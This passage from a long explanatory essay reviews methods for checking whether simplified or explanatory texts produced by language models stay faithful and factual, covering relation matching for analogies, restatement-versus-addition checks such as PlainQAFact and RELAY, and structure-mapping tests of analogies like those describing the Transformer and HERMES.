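The most promising repair is to match relations instead of words. A checker could extract the relations that the target shares with the base, discard the base and look for the relations in the other versions. S3 conveys two, and the five illustrative versions might contain them as follows:

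| Fresh version | Takes in all the words together | Gives some words more weight |
|---|---|---|
| A reader | Yes | Yes |
| A spotlight | No | Yes |
| A conductor | Yes | Yes |
| A messenger | No | No |
| Plain statement | Yes | Yes |
| Stability score | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Both relations pass, while the Birmingham claim stays at 0.2. The checker can also address the lack of support by comparing the relations directly with the source.

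It is hard to decide what the extraction step should discard. If it reduces S4 to "someone developed it", three of the five versions match, the score rises to 0.6 and the fabricated claim passes the check. Names, numbers and dates, such as the university in S4, therefore need an exact match, although details like the reader in S3 can vary. A relation can also be too vague to test anything. "The Transformer deals with words" would match all five versions, but it would also match most false sentences about the Transformer.

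A model that interprets a bad analogy charitably might also find a sensible relation in it, and the checker checks only the relations that someone has extracted. For instance, S3 may suggest that the Transformer understands the sentence, as a human reader does. Whether an analogy misleads people this way is separate from whether its intended relations recur.

Existing research offers some parts of such a check. *Teaching Through Analogies* (2026) tests whether pairing the parts of a familiar concept with those of an unfamiliar one improves models' explanations, and uses a model to rate how sound the mapping is. Shen and colleagues tried a prompt that keeps the relations and changes the subject. It produced more varied analogies than a basic request did, though they tended to be worse. A checker could use a similar prompt to generate comparisons that should match. Neither study tests a hallucination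 detector, so the error rate of relation matching is unknown.

A simpler repair, telling the rewriter to keep analogies, would let false analogies pass the check. If the rewriter follows the instruction, every analogy in the finished text appears in every rewrite and scores 1.0. That includes the reader analogy in S3, but also a false one such as "It is like a reader who takes one word at a time", which contradicts the source. The score then measures only whether the model followed the instruction. Telling a model to include some analogy when it simplifies the source afresh doesn't help either, because it may choose a different one each time.

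The remaining option is to leave figurative sentences out of the check. This avoids false positives on analogies, but it also misses any errors in those sentences. For example, the sentence about Hermes also describes what the HERMES framework does with a medical image, and that description could be wrong. A checker could skip only the comparison and test the rest of the sentence, but it would first have to separate the two.

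Figurative sentences are also hard to identify. "Attention" in the Transformer source and "memory" in a computer are both metaphors, so a filter that caught every metaphor would exclude a large part of many research papers. A looser filter would have to separate the metaphors that matter from those that don't, and Command R+ left metaphors in its text even when instructed to write literally. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri suspect that models can't reliably distinguish figurative from literal language, although they call for more research.

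### Where strictness is right

A strict detector makes sense when people will act on the text. Suppose a leaflet tells patients to take one tablet every eight hours and no more than three in a day. A simplified version adds that the medicine is like a phone battery, which needs charging when it runs low. The comparison correctly suggests that the effect wears off, but a patient in pain after four hours may conclude that it is time for another tablet. An editor can check a flagged sentence in a minute, and catching the error could prevent an overdose.

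This trade-off can be written as a rule. Let p be the probability that a sentence would mislead a reader. Flagging it is worthwhile if

> p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is as harmful as a false alarm, the detector should flag sentences that are more likely than not to mislead. If a miss is 99 times as harmful, it should flag any sentence with more than a 1% chance of misleading. Few analogies about dosage would pass that test, so "when in doubt, reject" is a reasonable instruction for text on that subject.

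Whether a reader infers an implied meaning may also depend on personal and cultural context, as Havaldar and colleagues acknowledge. It matters little if someone misses the point of a comparison in a story about language models, but nearly everyone who reads dosage instructions has to understand them.

However, this is a reason to compare the text strictly with the source rather than to use a stability score. If a model tends to turn "every eight hours" into "three times a day", most fresh versions will contain the change, so it will pass the stability check, even though a patient could then take all three tablets between breakfast and dinner. It is also a reason to have a person review flagged sentences, since deleting them automatically could leave patients with a technical term and no explanation.

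Not every part of a drug leaflet needs to meet the same standard. A sentence that compares the drug to a key stuck in a lock explains how it blocks an enzyme, but contains no instructions about what to take or when. An editor can therefore let that sentence depart from the source's wording, while still requiring the dosage instructions to keep every number and condition in the original.

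## Separating restatements from added explanations and checking each

The editor of the drug leaflet applies two standards to one text, and a checker can do the same with any simplified text:

1. Split the text into single claims.
2. Label each claim as a restatement of the source or an added explanation.
3. Check restatements against the source, and added explanations against outside evidence such as a reference work.
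4. Report a separate score for each group.

Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RELAY*, used this procedure to rate health summaries that language models had adapted to individual readers. A claim scores 1 if the evidence totally supports it, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it does not. The two scores are averages:

> faithfulness = (total score of the restatements) / (number of restatements)
>
> factuality = (total score of the added explanations) / (number of added explanations)

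Here is the procedure applied to three of the sentences about the Transformer, whose source says only that it is a language model built on attention, without recurrence or convolution:

| Claim | Label | Evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1. It does not read a sentence one word after another | Restatement | The source has "without recurrence" | 1 |
| S2. Earlier recurrent networks processed the words in order | Added explanation | Any textbook on the subject confirms it | 1 |
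| S4. Researchers at the University of Birmingham developed it | Added explanation | Reference works credit a team mostly from Google | 0 |

Faithfulness is 1 and factuality is 0.5, so the text conveys its source correctly but adds a false claim. This procedure flags only that claim, whereas literal grounding would also flag the useful background.

S3, which compares the Transformer to a reader who sees the whole sentence at once, fits neither label well. The two relations it conveys are restatements, but the comparison itself would fail a check against the source. If the checker labels the comparison an added explanation, a search might find a web page that also makes it, but that would show only that the comparison is popular. The search might also find that people's eyes rest on a few words at a time, which makes S3 literally false about readers, though it still explains attention well.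 Scoring the comparison 0 would lower factuality from 0.5 to 0.33 for no good reason. It is better to leave the comparison out of both scores and test it separately.

### Where the distinction comes from

The distinction comes from research on writing simplified text. In 2020, Srikanth and Li introduced the term "elaborative simplification" for adding definitions, explanations and clarifications. Earlier research had found that such additions help language learners, but most programs could do little more than look up definitions. They counted a sentence in the simplified article as an elaboration if the original didn't express its content, even in different words.

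They also rated how closely each addition depended on the article around it. "A deal between two countries is called a treaty" would fit into almost any article about treaties, and a dictionary can confirm it. In the story about mummies, the editor added that an artery could show whether the person had been healthy. Checking that sentence requires both some medical knowledge and the article, which explains that scientists look for hardened arteries. They rated 470 of the 1,299 additions as highly specific to their article. A check that uses only outside evidence may reject many of these.

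Srikanth and Li's method generated additions without checking whether they were true. In one addition, GPT-2 defined a government shutdown as a time "when there are no government services". The definition is short and clear, but it is wrong because essential services continue.

### PlainQAFact

You and Guo built this distinction into PlainQAFact, an automatic check for medical summaries. It labels whole sentences, so a sentence that mixes a restatement with an addition gets only one label. Its classifier is based on PubMedBERT, a small model trained on biomedical papers. You and Guo trained the classifier on PlainFact, their set of 2,740 annotated sentences from plain-language summaries. It labelled 77% of the held-out sentences correctly, while calling every sentence a restatement would be right for about 56% of the dataset.

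The rest of the method resembles QAGS and FEQA, which also test a text by asking questions about it:

1. A language model, Llama 3.1 8B, picks keywords from the sentence as expected answers.
2. A second model writes questions that those keywords answer.
3. A filter removes questions that the summary itself can't answer.
4. A further model looks for the answer to each remaining question. It searches only the scientific abstract if the sentence is a restatement. If the sentence is an added explanation, it also searches passages retrieved from medical textbooks and StatPearls, a clinical reference work.
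5. BERTScore measures how similar the answer is to the expected one.

One summary describes a contraceptive patch as a small, thin, adhesive square applied to the skin. PlainQAFact generated a question about what kind of square it was, but retrieved a passage about dressing a skin graft. The answer was therefore a gauze strip infused with petrolatum, and the correct description got a low score.

PlainQAFact then combines the two groups into one number:

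> PlainQAFact = (s × nₛ + e × nₑ) / (nₛ + nₑ)

Here s and e are the average scores of the restatements and the added explanations, and nₛ and nₑ are the numbers of sentences of each kind. Combining the two averages into one score discards much of the information from the classifier. A summary with eight restatements averaging 0.9 and two added explanations averaging 0.2 scores 0.76, the same as a summary whose ten sentences all score 0.76. It would be better to report s and e separately.

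#### How well it works

The summaries in PlainFact came from the researchers who wrote the abstracts, so You and Guo assumed that they were true. To obtain false ones, they had GPT-4o alter every sentence, for example by changing "two methods of birth control" to five. They did the same with 200 other summaries from CELLS, the larger collection from which PlainFact comes. A third dataset, FareBio, contains summaries that seven language models wrote from 25 papers, with whatever errors the models happened to make. These are the AUROCs for telling true summaries from false ones:

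| Method | PlainFact | CELLS | FareBio | PlainFact, added explanations only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlainQAFact | 0.964 | 0.938 | 0.661 | 0.833 |
| QAFactEval, which consults only the abstract | 0.964 | 0.935 | 0.816 | 0.793 |
| Llama 3.1 as judge | 0.853 | 0.834 | 0.830 | 0.670 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.992 | 0.993 | 0.757 | 0.887 |

On whole summaries, PlainQAFact did no better than QAFactEval, an older question-based method that doesn't distinguish restatements from additions. PlainQAFact did better on the added explanations, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance at the 5% level (p = 0.056). GPT-4o beat both on everything except FareBio, where QAFactEval did better. GPT-4o is an old model, and a current one would probably do better. GPT-4o also took about 2 seconds per summary, compared with 30 for PlainQAFact, but its scores varied much more from run to run.

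The high scores on PlainFact and CELLS partly reflect an easy test, because a summary with an error in every sentence is far easier to recognise than one with a single invented line. Some of the alterations may not be errors, since the instructions allowed GPT-4o to replace a word with a more general one, such as "dog" with "animal", as simplifiers routinely do.

PlainQAFact did badly on FareBio, which is closer to real use. That result is uncertain because only 33 of the 207 summaries counted as false, and You and Guo traced nearly half of the apparent errors in a sample of 324 sentences to wrong labels in the dataset.

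Better evidence for the two-part check comes from tests in which You and Guo changed one component at a time. On sentences that the classifier had labelled as added explanations, PlainQAFact's AUROC was 0.727 with only the abstract and 0.810 with the two reference works as well. Retrieving passages for every sentence, including restatements, lowered the overall AUROC from 0.964 to 0.932, below the 0.943 it had without retrieval. Extra passages seem to make the check worse when the abstract already contains the answer. These gains may be somewhat inflated because the classifier had trained on most of the test sentences.

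Even with the reference works, added explanations were much harder to check than restatements, for which the AUROC was 0.948.

#### When the classifier is wrong

One summary said that the review looked at how well certain methods prevented pregnancy. This restates the abstract's phrase "contraceptive effectiveness", but the classifier apparently labeled it an added explanation. When asked what the methods were meant to prevent, PlainQAFact answered "cycle control", so the sentence failed the check even though it was faithful.

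The opposite mistake is to classify an added explanation as a restatement. The checker then does what a literal grounding check would do and compares the sentence with the abstract, which can't confirm it.

Of the 57 errors in the sample that came from PlainQAFact itself rather than from wrong labels in FareBio, 13 were misclassified sentences and 16 involved numbers. One summary cut off a range of figures so that it ended in 0, but the keyword step had picked out "physicians", so no question tested the figures. If a text contains doses or risks, someone should check its numbers against the source separately.

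More training data might improve the classifier, but people also find the distinction hard, and PlainFact's annotators agreed only moderately. In Srikanth and Li's study, two experts who read both articles in full agreed well on what was an addition (a kappa of 0.75). Crowdworkers who saw only five to seven sentences of each article agreed much less with the experts (0.37). The crowdworkers also had less training, but a labeller who sees only part of the source will mistake some restatements for additions.

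### The cost of personalised summaries

Chan and colleagues split summaries into claims instead of sentences, because one sentence can contain both a restatement and an added explanation. GPT-4o-mini extracted the claims and labelled each as one or the other. GPT-5.2 then checked the restatements against the scientific abstract and the added explanations against five passages retrieved from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers.

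Three medical annotators independently judged 77 of the claims, and GPT-5.2 agreed with the majority on 70 (90.9%). Its agreement with each annotator was between 87% and 92%, about the same as the annotators' agreement with each other. This is encouraging, but the percentages don't correct for chance. Since most restatements are well supported, a judge could often agree with the annotators by approving nearly everything. Chan and colleagues also don't report agreement figures for the labels, and GPT-5.2 can't give the right verdict if a wrong label has sent it to the wrong evidence.

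They compared plain summaries from five models with summaries adapted to a reader. In some versions the prompt contained the reader's survey answers, either as a list or as a first-person story. In others it contained examples of what the same reader, or a similar one, had wanted explained before. All 30 combinations of a model and a method of personalisation scored lower than the same model's plain summaries on both faithfulness and factuality. These are the results for the versions with a list of survey answers:

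| Model | Faithfulness, plain | Faithfulness, personalised | Factuality, plain | Factuality, personalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.952 | 0.940 | 0.671 | 0.515 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.642 | 0.509 |
| MedGemma-27B | 0.964 | 0.935 | 0.606 | 0.505 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.943 | 0.938 | 0.628 | 0.550 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.919 | 0.865 | 0.596 | 0.456 |

Most of the loss is in the added explanations. A single average over all claims would have made the loss look smaller and hidden its source.

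In return, the summaries supplied more of the definitions, background and examples that readers requested. With GPT-5.2, the share supplied rose from 0.329 to 0.554. Some personalised summaries also reinforced biases about protected groups. The rate was highest with Qwen3-4B and the first-person story, at 6.5% of summaries, and zero with GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 also judged the summaries for bias, but its bias judgments matched those of the majority of annotators on only 60% of the summaries they reviewed.

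Five passages from research papers often fail to cover simple background, because researchers rarely write down what their colleagues already know. This is a more likely explanation for GPT-5.2's factuality score of 0.509 than about half of its additions being wrong. Personalised explanations may also use more everyday material, which would be even harder to find in PubMed. The fall in factuality could therefore reflect more false claims, more claims that PubMed doesn't cover, or both.

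Personalisation may still be worth the risk. In a separate part of the study, 50 people without medical training read expert summaries of three reviews. For three other reviews, they questioned a chatbot and then read a summary based on the conversation. They scored 9.83 out of 12 on comprehension questions after the personalised summaries and 9.03 after the expert ones. Everyone read the expert summaries first, and the personalised ones were shorter, so personalisation may not explain the whole difference.

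### Other places to draw the line

Researchers have proposed several other ways to avoid treating every addition as an error. Three of them would probably classify the Transformer sentences like this:

| Approach | S1, restatement | S2, true background | S3, analogy | S4, invention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label harmless additions as benign | Consistent | Benign | Benign, if the reader accepts the comparison | Unwanted |
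| Extract only verifiable claims | Goes to a web search | Goes to a web search | Mostly left out | Goes to a web search |
| Name the kind of support | Deduction that assumes knowledge of recurrence | No support | None of the proposed kinds | No support |

#### Benign hallucinations

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls an addition "benign" if the source doesn't support it but world knowledge, common sense or logic does, so that a reader finds it acceptable or welcome. Contradictions and false additions are "unwanted", and anything on which people might reasonably disagree is "questionable". The benign label fits S3 better than the two-part check does, but it is a verdict and doesn't specify what evidence the checker should look for.

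A model's ranking can depend on which kinds of hallucination are counted. In a set of difficult summaries, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked fourth of ten models when only unwanted hallucinations were counted. It fell to joint seventh when benign and questionable ones were included, because it added a good deal of harmless material.

Annotators agreed fairly well when choosing between consistent and unwanted (an alpha of 0.748, where 1 is perfect agreement), and less well when the grey labels were included (0.58). The best automatic detector reached a balanced accuracy of only 58%, where guessing gets 50%, even though the test counted benign additions as acceptable. Bao and colleagues chose summaries on which detectors disagreed, so this understates how well detectors do on ordinary text. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports 71.9% on the same benchmark for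 a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with a newer prompting method.

#### Verifiable claims only

*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extracts only claims that describe a single event or state in the real world, leaving out advice, opinions and fiction. It then searches Google for each claim and uses a model to check whether the results support it. One example of content it leaves out is an analogy, "Betacyanin is like a superhero cape" (betacyanin is a red plant pigment). Older methods extracted such sentences as facts and lowered the text's score because of them.

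People seem to prefer this kind of extraction. Three annotators compared VeriScore's lists of claims with those of an older method, SAFE, and chose VeriScore's in 93% of 360 judgments. The method is still in use. *VeriFastScore* (2025) is a faster version that keeps the focus on verifiable claims, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore as its main measure, with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

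VeriScore has a serious gap when used on simplified text. It doesn't compare the text with its source, so a sentence that misreports a paper passes if its claim happens to be true. Its final score also rewards a text for containing many supported claims, which is an odd goal for a simplification. The extraction step is still a useful filter before the two-part check, as long as someone reviews the analogies it removes.

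#### Kinds of support

*From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* (Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig, 2026) proposes telling readers how a source supports each statement. Its candidate labels include direct quotation, paraphrase, deduction, induction, and support that depends on an extra assumption. For example, if a source reports that the cat sat on the mat, the claim that an animal sat there depends on the assumption that cats are animals.

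These labels would refine the check on restatements. A computer can verify a quotation by matching the words, but a person has to confirm S1's assumption that "without recurrence" means not reading word by word. They would help less with additions, which the source doesn't support in any of these ways. Sarkar and colleagues have not yet built or tested the full set of labels. They also see a danger in the category for assumptions, because almost any inference depends on something unstated.

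#### Clarification in translation

Translators have long added words to help a new audience, a practice known as explicitation. In *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, Vasileva and Sim (2026) found cases where language models did this well. One model's Italian translation of "Al's was around the corner" specified that Al's was a shop, and another example expands "NSW" to "New South Wales". But a Dutch translation of "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" replaced "its" with North Korea's, though the sentence did not specify the country. The guess may well have been right, but Vasileva and Sim count it as a confabulation and warn that it could be politically sensitive.

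The detector flags two or more neighbouring words in a translation that match nothing in the original. On 197 Italian sentences, it caught 17 of 22 real additions and wrongly flagged 59 sentences, a precision of 0.22. Only three of the 59 were clearly explicitation, where the translator adds words to clarify the original. Most of the others came from faulty word matching or ordinary differences between the languages, such as Italian using several words for "get". Excluding those three would have raised the precision only to 0.23.

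A checker should look at what the detector flagged before attributing false positives to helpful additions. Such additions may account for a larger share of false positives in simplified text, where writers add explanations on purpose, and in text from newer models, since the 197 translations date from 2023.

### Additions that get the wrong verdict

Outside evidence is often missing. When Song and colleagues had people compare 320 claims with search results, the results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 3% and were inconclusive for the rest. They then read the full web pages for 15 of the inconclusive claims, searching further where necessary, and found that one claim was confirmed and another weakly contradicted.

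VeriScore nevertheless labels both contradicted and inconclusive claims "unsupported", and Chan and colleagues' scoring also has no separate value for missing evidence. This repeats the mistake of literal grounding with a different reference, because it penalises a claim for being absent from the search results. If a text has ten added explanations, and the evidence confirms six, contradicts one and doesn't cover three, its factuality is 0.6, the same as for a text with six confirmed and four contradicted. Reporting the three counts would show the difference, and the checker could pass the uncovered claims to someone who knows the subject.

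A true addition can also mislead readers about the source. Chan and colleagues examined conversations from five people whose comprehension was clearly lower with the chatbot. One had asked about a review of programmes to improve health in childcare settings. The chatbot described what such programmes often include, but the review had found little or no effect on children's diet or physical activity. The reader then chose answers that contradicted the review's conclusions. Five cases can't prove that the added background caused the mistakes, and the low scores may partly be chance. But the problem is plausible, and separate faithfulness and factuality checks would miss it because each claim could pass its own check. Someone has to read the addition alongside the finding it explains and consider what a reader would conclude from both.

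The most serious weakness is that the classifier can mistake a made-up claim for an added explanation, so the claim is never checked against the source. Suppose the simplified text about the Transformer adds "The researchers tested it on 40 languages". The source doesn't mention this, so the classifier labels it an added explanation. A search finds an unrelated study that tested a Transformer on 40 languages, and the judge accepts the claim. A plain comparison with the source would have flagged it.

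The label itself causes this problem. Labeling a claim an addition means deciding that the source doesn't contain it, which is also true of a badly garbled restatement. "It relies on recurrence" could therefore be labeled an addition and checked against outside evidence, and a search might find a later design that combines the two.

Two changes to the procedure would prevent most of these escapes. The checker should compare every claim with the source before labelling it, and fail any claim that the source contradicts. It should then choose which evidence to accept based on what the claim is about. If the claim is about what this study did or found, only the source can support it, and it counts against the claim if the source doesn't mention it. If the claim is about the world in general, like S2, outside evidence is enough.

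This rule needs the whole paper as the source, because a summary may report methods and results that the abstract leaves out.

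## Judging whether an analogy is sound

The two-part check does not cover S3, which compares the Transformer to a reader who sees the whole sentence at once and looks hardest at the words that matter. But the comparison leads people to believe things about the Transformer that can be true or false, so a checker has to identify those beliefs before testing the analogy.

### What carries over from base to target

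Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, proposed a theory of how people interpret analogies. They pair objects in the base with objects in the target, then carry over the relations between the objects and leave most of the objects' own attributes behind. An attribute describes one thing, such as the sun being yellow. A relation links two or more, such as a planet revolving around the sun. In symbols,

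> if bᵢ → tᵢ and bⱼ → tⱼ, then R(bᵢ, bⱼ) → R(tᵢ, tⱼ)

where the b's are objects in the base, the t's are their counterparts in the target, and R is a relation. Someone who hears that the hydrogen atom is like the solar system pairs the sun with the nucleus and a planet with the electron. They conclude that the electron revolves around the nucleus, but not that the nucleus is yellow.

People don't carry over every relation when they draw an analogy. The sun is hotter and more massive than the planets, but when people compare the atom to the solar system, only the difference in mass carries over. Mass, distance, attraction and orbit form a connected system in which a change to one affects the others, and temperature isn't part of that system. Gentner calls this preference for connected relations systematicity.

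The theory explains why a good analogy can look nothing like its target. In Gentner's example, a battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to provide power, and their shapes and sizes don't matter. The theory also explains why S3 works even though people's eyes don't really take in a whole sentence at once. Gentner describes a base the way people think of it, so S3 needs only the ordinary idea of taking in a sentence at a glance.

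A well-structured analogy can still lead to a false conclusion. Physicists gave up the idea that electrons circle the nucleus as planets circle the sun, even though the two systems correspond neatly. Gentner and Jeziorski (1993), in *The shift from metaphor to analogy in Western science*, call the inferences drawn from an analogy "only conjectures" and treat checking them as a separate process. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025), an overview of the field, lists three checks: the correspondences must be consistent, the inferences must not contradict what is known about the target, and, if the analogy has a purpose, the inferences should be relevant to it.

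Sadi Carnot did some of this checking in 1824, when he compared a heat engine to a waterfall. As Gentner and Jeziorski describe, he matched the height of the fall with the difference in temperature, and the quantity of water with the quantity of heat. The power of each system depends on both factors. A waterfall's power is also exactly proportional to its height, but Carnot wrote that he did not know whether a heat engine's power was proportional to the temperature difference, and left that question open for investigation. Few simplified texts are this clear about which parts of a comparison hold.

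### Saying where the comparison breaks down

Science teachers have a procedure for this, called Teaching with Analogies, which Glynn and colleagues developed. A guide from CSUN (California State University, Northridge) lists its six operations:

1. Introduce the target concept.
2. Review the base, which the guide calls the analogue.
3. Identify the relevant features of both.
4. Map the similarities.
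5. Indicate the limitations of the analogy.
6. Draw conclusions.

A teaching page from USC applies the same steps to a comparison between a cell and a Lego brick. Both are small units that make up larger structures, but a teacher would point out at the fifth step that a brick can't grow or divide. Gray and Holyoak, two psychologists who study analogy, also recommend explaining an analogy's limits, according to BOLD's *How can analogies promote learning?* They say younger pupils need the most guidance because they are more likely to focus on superficial similarities.

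Someone reading a simplified paper alone has no teacher to notice their confusion and correct the mistake, so the text itself has to prevent any serious misunderstanding.

### The test, applied to S3

Structure mapping and the teaching procedure can be combined into a test with five steps:

1. Name the base and the target.
2. List which parts correspond.
3. Restate each correspondence as a literal claim about the target.
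4. Check each claim against the source, or against outside evidence if it is general background.
5. List what else a reader might wrongly carry over.

In S3, the base is a person reading and the target is the Transformer's use of attention. The source is still the single sentence about the Transformer.

| In the base | In the target | Literal claim | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the whole sentence at once | Parallel processing | It processes the words of its input together | "Attention, without recurrence" |
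| Looks hardest at the words that matter | Attention weights | It draws more on some words than on others | "Attention" |

A checker who doesn't know these terms can look at the standard formula for attention:

> Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Each word has three lists of numbers, called its query, key and value, which form the rows of Q, K and V. To process a word, the network scores every word by multiplying the first word's query by each word's key and dividing by √d, where d is the length of a key. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the network uses these to average the values. If three words score 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. "Looking hardest" at the word that scores 2 means giving it about two-thirds of the weight. "At once" means that the formula does this for all the words in one calculation.

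The fifth step is harder because S3 could suggest several things that it doesn't state:

- **Human understanding:** A person who looks hardest at the important words usually knows why they are important. The Transformer calculates its weights from numbers that it learned in training, and nothing in the source implies that it understands a sentence as a person does.
- **A single focus:** A person might pick out the same few words for the whole sentence. The Transformer calculates a separate set of weights for each word.
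- **Writing all at once:** Most language models that use this design process a prompt in parallel but write their answer one token at a time.

An analogy's suggestion of human understanding probably matters most to a lay reader and is easy to miss. *Improving University Life Science Instruction with Analogies* examined the teaching plans of 75 graduate teaching assistants who had learned to use a structured tool for designing analogies. Most used it systematically, but the paper still found "unaddressed anthropomorphic logic" in some of their analogies, which treated things as if they had human thoughts or aims.

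S3 passes the test, though a careful editor might add a limit to it:

> It is like a reader who sees the whole sentence at once and looks hardest at the words that matter, but it finds those words by calculation and may not understand them as a person would.

The source doesn't contain this exception either, so a detector that requires literal grounding would be more likely to flag the sentence, even though the exception makes it less misleading.

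### A swift messenger

The story about the medical imaging system HERMES describes the god Hermes as known for "speed and efficiency", then calls the system a "swift messenger" between an initial prompt and the finished segmentation, or outline. Argese and colleagues think the hybrid detector was wrong to flag this passage because they consider the analogy creative but "semantically correct".

The comparison suggests at least two literal claims. One is that HERMES takes in a request and delivers a result, which is true of nearly any program. Another is that HERMES is fast. That depends on the particular system, so only the source can support it.

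The paper that Argese and colleagues cite for the story is *Training Like a Medical Resident* (2024). It presents Hermes as more accurate and easier to extend, without advertising it as fast. Its supplement compares two versions of Hermes with the networks they build on, averaging the time to process an image over 100 runs on the same type of chip:

| Network | Without Hermes | With Hermes |
|---|---|---|
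| ResUNet | 0.13 seconds | 0.16 seconds |
| MedFormer | 0.19 seconds | 0.20 seconds |

Hermes makes the first network about 23% slower and the second about 5% slower. These delays are small, and 0.16 seconds is fast by everyday standards. But a reader told that a system resembles a god famous for speed will probably assume it is faster than its competitors, which the paper's figures don't support.

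The main benefit is accuracy. Across eleven datasets, adding Hermes to ResUNet and training it on all of them together raised the average Dice score from 82.65 to 84.95. The Dice score measures how well a predicted outline overlaps with the correct one, with 100 a perfect match. On whole-body PET scans, the score rose from 65.52 to 73.69. The messenger analogy leaves out this improvement. Also, a messenger delivers something that already exists, while a segmentation system has to work out the outline itself.

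The shared name probably prompted the comparison, but it doesn't strengthen the analogy, since anyone naming a product can choose a god with flattering qualities. Under one of Gentner and Jeziorski's principles, only commonalities between base and target support an analogy, so other associations add nothing.

*Training Like a Medical Resident* already contains a better analogy. According to the abstract of its 2023 version, the training of medical residents inspired the method. Hermes learns from many datasets instead of specialising in one, just as residents learn from many kinds of patients and scans. This comparison explains where the improvement comes from and would pass even a literal check.

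Argese and colleagues may have cited the wrong paper, because the story's references to an "initial prompt" and to "FM" don't match the paper's wording. If the story describes a different system called HERMES, that system might be fast. Either way, they call the analogy correct without giving evidence for the speed claim.

The hybrid detector also missed this problem. It could flag "HERMES", which is capitalised, but not "swift". It was wrong to flag "HERMES", since that is the system's name. The sentence still needed checking, but for a reason the detector could not have identified.

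### How often analogies help or mislead

Much of the evidence that analogies help comes from problem solving. *Teaching by Analogy* (Gray and Holyoak, 2021) describes an experiment by Gick and Holyoak in which participants had to find a way to destroy a tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour would also damage the healthy tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Some participants had first read a story about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads at the same time.

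In experiments Gick and Holyoak published in the early 1980s, about 10% of people found this solution without the story, about 30% found it after reading the story, and about 75% found it once they were told the story might help. An analogy in a simplified text has an advantage because it names both the base and the target, so the reader doesn't have to notice the connection. But solving a puzzle is a different skill from understanding a research paper, so we can't tell from these figures how much S3 would help its readers.

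Studies in schools are closer to the purpose of simplified text. Gentner cites research in which pupils of about eight or nine understood the day-night cycle better when teachers guided their comparisons and pointed out what corresponded. In another study, secondary pupils learned algebra better by comparing worked examples. This result is less relevant because both examples came from the same subject and neither served as a familiar base for something new.

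*Analogies as tools for meaning making in elementary science education* describes two classroom studies. Pupils aged 8 to 9 learned about electric circuits through a loop of string, and pupils aged 10 to 11 learned about photosynthesis through baking a cake. The paper concludes that an analogy's effect depends on how the teacher presents it and how much the pupils help to map it. People who read an analogy usually don't map it aloud, so they may benefit less than these pupils did.

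Much of this research can't show how much analogies help. According to the University of Akron's *Using Analogies*, studies tend to be qualitative, and students who understand a concept better may not score higher on multiple-choice tests of facts. It also reports that analogies are particularly useful for students who already misunderstand the concept.

A case in *Teaching and Learning with Analogies* illustrates that use. A teacher found that a ninth-grade class thought a torch used up electric current, which seemed reasonable because the light dims as the batteries run down. The teacher compared the current to a continuous train on a closed track. The carriages keep going round and none disappears, so the analogy corrects the mistake. It could also create a new one, because a pupil might assume electrons travel through the wire as fast as a train, when they usually drift at less than a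 millimetre per second. *Teaching and Learning with Analogies* calls analogies "two-edged swords" for this reason.

In 1989, Spiro and colleagues argued more generally against relying on a single analogy, drawing on how medical students learn difficult concepts. One of their examples compares a muscle fibre to a rowing crew. Tiny molecular arms inside the fibre pull much as rowers pull on their oars, but rowers pull in time with each other, while the arms pull at different moments. They argued that learners' understanding tends to stay limited to what an analogy covers, even after they have met more accurate information. They recommended using several analogies, each chosen to correct the faults of another.

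Gentner and Jeziorski are more cautious about combining analogies, because the mappings can contradict each other. They accept that different analogies can explain separate parts of a target, but only with firm rules about which analogy applies where. A medical course has time to teach such rules, but in a short article, one analogy with a clear limit is probably safer than three that the reader has to reconcile.

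None of these studies measures how many people form a false belief about a research paper because of an analogy in a simplified version. An editor who is unsure about an analogy can ask a few of the intended readers what they conclude from it. For the HERMES story, the editor could ask, "Is this system faster than similar ones?" If most of them say yes, the analogy implies that it is, even if the writer didn't intend that.

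### Language models as writers and judges of analogies

Early research on whether language models can reason by analogy produced conflicting results. Gentner describes a 2023 study in which GPT-3 did well compared with people on a set of analogy problems. In a 2024 study with similar problems that were not in the training data, GPT-3 and GPT-4 did substantially worse than people. Both models are now long out of date. The problems also had definite answers, while an explanatory analogy can be correct in one respect and misleading in another.

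*Unlocking Scientific Concepts* (2025) is more relevant because it tested analogies written by a language model in high schools. The analogies improved students' understanding, particularly in biology, but students needed guidance from teachers to avoid relying too much on the analogies and becoming overconfident. This is a concern for simplified text, which people usually read without a teacher. Asking readers whether an explanation was clear is also less likely to reveal a misunderstanding if they are overconfident.

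In *Teaching Through Analogies*, the model rates only how soundly an analogy maps its parts. A high rating would not show that HERMES is fast, because the mapping from a quick god to a quick program is consistent whether or not HERMES is actually fast.

A model is likely to be more useful if it does the steps separately. Asking it whether an analogy is "faithful to the paper" may lead it to apply the literal standard that made GPT 5.1 too strict in the study by Argese and colleagues. Instead, a checker can ask the model to list everything a reader would infer about the target, in plain sentences that don't mention the base. A separate call can then compare each sentence with the source. The result is also easier for a person to review, since "HERMES is faster than similar systems" is much easier to check than "HERMES is a swift messenger".

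The list is the weak point, because a model that reads the HERMES story generously might leave out the speed. The prompt can reduce this risk by requiring the model to account for every descriptive word in the comparison, including "swift", and to list conclusions the writer probably did not intend. Current models know enough about most subjects to suggest plausible misunderstandings, but only readers can confirm which ones occur.

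### When a flag is deserved

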